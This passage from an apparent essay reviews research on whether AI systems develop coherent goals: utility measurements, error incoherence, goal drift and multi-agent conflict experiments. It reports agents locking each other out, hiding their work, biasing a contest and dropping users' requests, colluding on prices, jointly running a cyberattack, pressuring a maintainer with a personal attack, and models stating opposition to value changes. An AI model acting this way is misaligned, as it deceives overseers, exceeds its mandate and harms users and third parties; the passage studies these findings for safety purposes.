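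DragonGod's main evidence is that evolution selected mammals for leaving descendants, but mammals came to value play, friendship and love for their own sake. This shows that strong selection pressure can produce capable creatures whose goal is not what they were selected for. It is weaker evidence about systems that engineers can deliberately redesign, and DragonGod describes the essay as low-confidence speculation.

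In the replies, one commenter accepted that values depend on context but expected agents to resolve conflicts between the values they care about, so pursuing one value would interfere less with the others. Such an agent still wouldn't want to become a utility maximiser in every situation, because that would mean giving up values it already has. This is closer to the coalition Ngo describes than to a merger.

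Another commenter objected that agents with malleable values could build a strongly coherent optimiser without changing themselves, as people might. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design one, since capable systems come from search processes such as training. The commenter answered that a designer can always put a mind inside a loop that checks its plans against a fixed goal, though this would be inefficient at first.

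A harness is a natural place for such a loop. Many separate models could propose plans, and a short program could always choose the plan that scores highest on one fixed scale. The system's choices would then serve one goal, even if none of the models had that goal.

### More consistent preferences in larger models

DragonGod asked for demonstrations of systems that become more coherent as developers scale them up. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) published such measurements in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed answers. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

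They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model chooses x over y should then be

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference in average utility into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and a variance of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. The better the fitted averages and variances predict choices that weren't used to fit them, the more consistent the model's preferences are.

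The utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models. A model choosing at random would have cyclic preferences in a quarter of the sampled groups of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

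These results are evidence against the view that models' stated preferences are random, but the wording and format of the questions matter. If a model always picks the first option, averaging its answers over both orders makes it look indifferent. This is a reasonable way to remove a bias, but an agent doing a task usually sees its options once, in one order, so its actual choices may be less consistent than the averages. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' apparent cultural preferences changed considerably with the format of the questions.

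The forced choice also hides gaps in a model's preferences, because a model with no preference between a parrot and a painting still has to pick one. Mazeika and colleagues treat firmer choices as a sign that preferences are becoming more complete, but these choices alone can't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference.

It is also unclear why the preferences became more consistent. Larger models had utilities more similar to one another, even across model families, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is due to overlapping training data. If so, larger models may have learned a more consistent picture of what people value and how an assistant should answer. Coherence would then have increased without any of the three pressures, because nobody had to penalise cycles or reward long-term planning.

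One of the results even suggests a lack of coherence over time. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, and such curves fitted better as models grew. Suppose an agent values money t months away at 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its face value. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, which it values at $923. But if both payments are delayed by a year, it values them at $455 and $480 and prefers the $1,200. If it applies the same curve again after the year has passed, it will prefer the $1,000, so it may pay to switch to the $1,200 and later pay to switch back. The experiment didn't follow any model over time, so it can't show whether one would do this.

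Mazeika and colleagues also tested a prediction like Omohundro's. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more opposed to large changes in their values. The researchers stress that these stated preferences don't show that models actively resist such changes.

### Are failures consistent or random?

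Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a consistent fault, while one that gives a different wrong answer each time doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. The researchers gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct answer, and variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if all the error is consistent and 1 if it is all random.

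The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions need more reasoning and could have caused this pattern, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar. This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but the direction of cause is still uncertain, because a model may reason for longer when it has already become confused.

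The effect of model size depended on task difficulty. As Qwen3 models increased in size up to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more coherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to that point, but bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The networks seem to have learned the correct target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably. This is the study's most direct evidence about goal pursuit, although the networks had one simple goal and a perfect example to copy.

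Because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its incoherence is 25%. A larger model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06. Its incoherence is 60%, but its behaviour varies less than the small model's and its total error is a quarter as large.

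Combining separate attempts reduces the random part of a model's error. With o4-mini, variance fell roughly in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging ten answers from the larger model in the example would lower its variance to 0.006 and its incoherence to 13%. A harness can combine attempts without a component that monitors the whole system. This works for plans and answers but not for actions that can't be undone, since an agent can't send ten different emails and average the results. Giving models larger reasoning budgets also reduced incoherence slightly, except for Sonnet 4.

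Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing. A more capable model may then pursue it more consistently, and the researchers worry that this kind of bias would become the main source of failure. Their own tasks had clear correct answers, so training for them rewarded roughly the right thing.

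These findings are compatible with *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated answers and gave each utility a variance, which removed much of the randomness that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. A model can have stable preferences on average and still behave unpredictably in any one run. The claim that pressure for coherence produces unified goal-directed systems requires both stable average preferences and consistent behavior across runs, because an agent with one stable set of goals has to act on them each time.

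### Keeping to a goal in the prompt

Other researchers test whether agents keep to an assigned goal when something in their surroundings pulls them away from it. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) measured goal drift, the gradual departure from an assigned goal, in runs of more than 100,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted so little that the researchers considered their test too simple for models of its ability.

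*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports similar results for newer models. In a simulated stock market, agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund while the researchers tried to draw them towards other aims. Most recent models kept to the goal under the standard forms of pressure. Ambiguous prompts caused some of the remaining drift. A model's tendency to obey higher-ranking instructions over lower-ranking ones was a poor predictor of how well it resisted pressure.

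An agent can also inherit drift from the history it receives. If it takes over a conversation in which the goal has already slipped, it may continue in the new direction. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found and the spread of cheating in Vaid's teams work in a similar way. Passing the full history between separate agents can therefore make them behave alike because they inherit the same drift. A fresh agent that receives only the original goal and a list of facts might drift less.

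Resistance to drift is evidence of task coherence but only weak evidence of unity, because the goals in these tests came from prompts. An agent that maximises a hedge fund's profits in one run would presumably work just as steadily for a charity in the next. Arike and colleagues note that their test doesn't cover goals that a model acquires in training. Those are the goals that would have to persist across situations in a unified system.

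### Three copies with conflicting instructions

If a model's weights contained one overriding goal, copies of the model should be able to cooperate in pursuing it. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic put copies of the same model in conflict. Three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. They worked on separate machines and had access to a fourth, which held the program. None initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, and each run lasted up to four hours.

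With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They undid each other's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes:

- Force: one agent locks the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents give up.
- Truce: all three agree on a way to end the conflict.
- No settlement: the conflict is still going on when time runs out.

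Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs (about 118 of 120). Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Sonnet 5 had the second-highest rate of truces. Conflicts between agents running Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models mostly ended within two hours.

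Newer models therefore did better overall, but more capable models did not always do better, as Sonnet 5's high rank shows. In some runs, Mythos agents first won by force, then restored the others' access and made peace. Anthropic warns that more capable agents can also take forceful action more quickly.

Identical weights did not give the copies one goal. They fought over instructions they had just received, so the prompt influenced their aims more than their shared weights did. However, the truces show that the weights matter too. In almost every Mythos 5 run, all three agents stopped treating their instructions as something to achieve no matter what, even though nobody had told them to look for a compromise. Training can apparently give copies a shared disposition that overrides their separate goals, but a disposition to make peace is still far from one stable set of goals across situations.

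The terms of a truce also matter. In many runs, agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and left the decision to a person with the authority to make it. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest for the best-performing version of the program. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. Like the committee members who give up their vetoes, the agents had agreed on a common rule, but they did so without their users' consent.

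Agents with separate goals can also behave as a unit without a truce. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. A customer would have faced something close to a single seller, although the agents shared neither a goal nor a memory.

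Copies also tend to act alike when it hurts them. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Similar models may simply make similar choices in similar situations, which is a simpler explanation for this behaviour than a common plan.

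### What each outcome would mean for safety

If pressure does produce agents with stable goals in their weights, the standard arguments about resisting shutdown and gathering resources would apply to them, and supervisors would need a way to find out what the goals were. Mazeika and colleagues made some progress on this by training simple classifiers to estimate a model's utilities from its activations. The classifiers were more accurate for larger models. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training data. But both methods started from answers to questions that the researchers had thought to ask, so they could miss a goal that affects only situations nobody has tested.

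Systems are easier to supervise if they stay modular and keep their goals in external records. Supervisors can read a task list and change a goal by editing a file instead of retraining a model. In the thousand-agent project that Martin describes, for example, people or other programs could check the shared database to see what each agent was working on.

Even if supervisors can read an agent's recorded goal, that goal may not be the one that guides the agent. In YC-Bench, for example, Grok 4.20's notes did not guide its choices. Supervisors can test this by changing the recorded goal and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. They also have to control who can write to the record, because an attacker or another agent could edit the goal just as easily. Supervisors can't rely on agents' own accounts of what they have done, since some agents disguised their work during Anthropic's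 conflict test.

Separate agents can still pursue a harmful aim together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of OpenAI agents that jointly carried out a cyberattack. They exchanged methods on a message board, which made them more capable than they would have been alone. The Foundation knows of no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the attack. Agents can check one another only if at least one objects, and copies of one model are likely to share blind spots.

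A harmful aim doesn't have to be permanent or ambitious either. Anthropic (2026) recounts an incident in which a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into reversing the decision. Its goal was tightly bounded, since it was trying to get one piece of code accepted. Drexler's limits on time and resources would restrict the damage such an agent could do, but they wouldn't stop it from choosing a harmful method.

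If AI systems remain incoherent, accidents become a larger concern than coherent pursuit of a bad goal. The remedies are mostly familiar from engineering: independent checks, limits on what one agent can change, and actions that people can reverse. These also offer some protection against a coherent agent with a bad goal, but unlike random errors, such an agent may look for ways around them.

Incoherence also offers some protection. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents' inability to pursue goals steadily over long contexts currently limits the risk of deception and manipulation. A plan to deceive a supervisor for a month will fail if the agent loses track of it after a day. Developers who make agents better at long tasks weaken this protection, even if the agents' goals stay in their prompts and no single agent controls the whole system.
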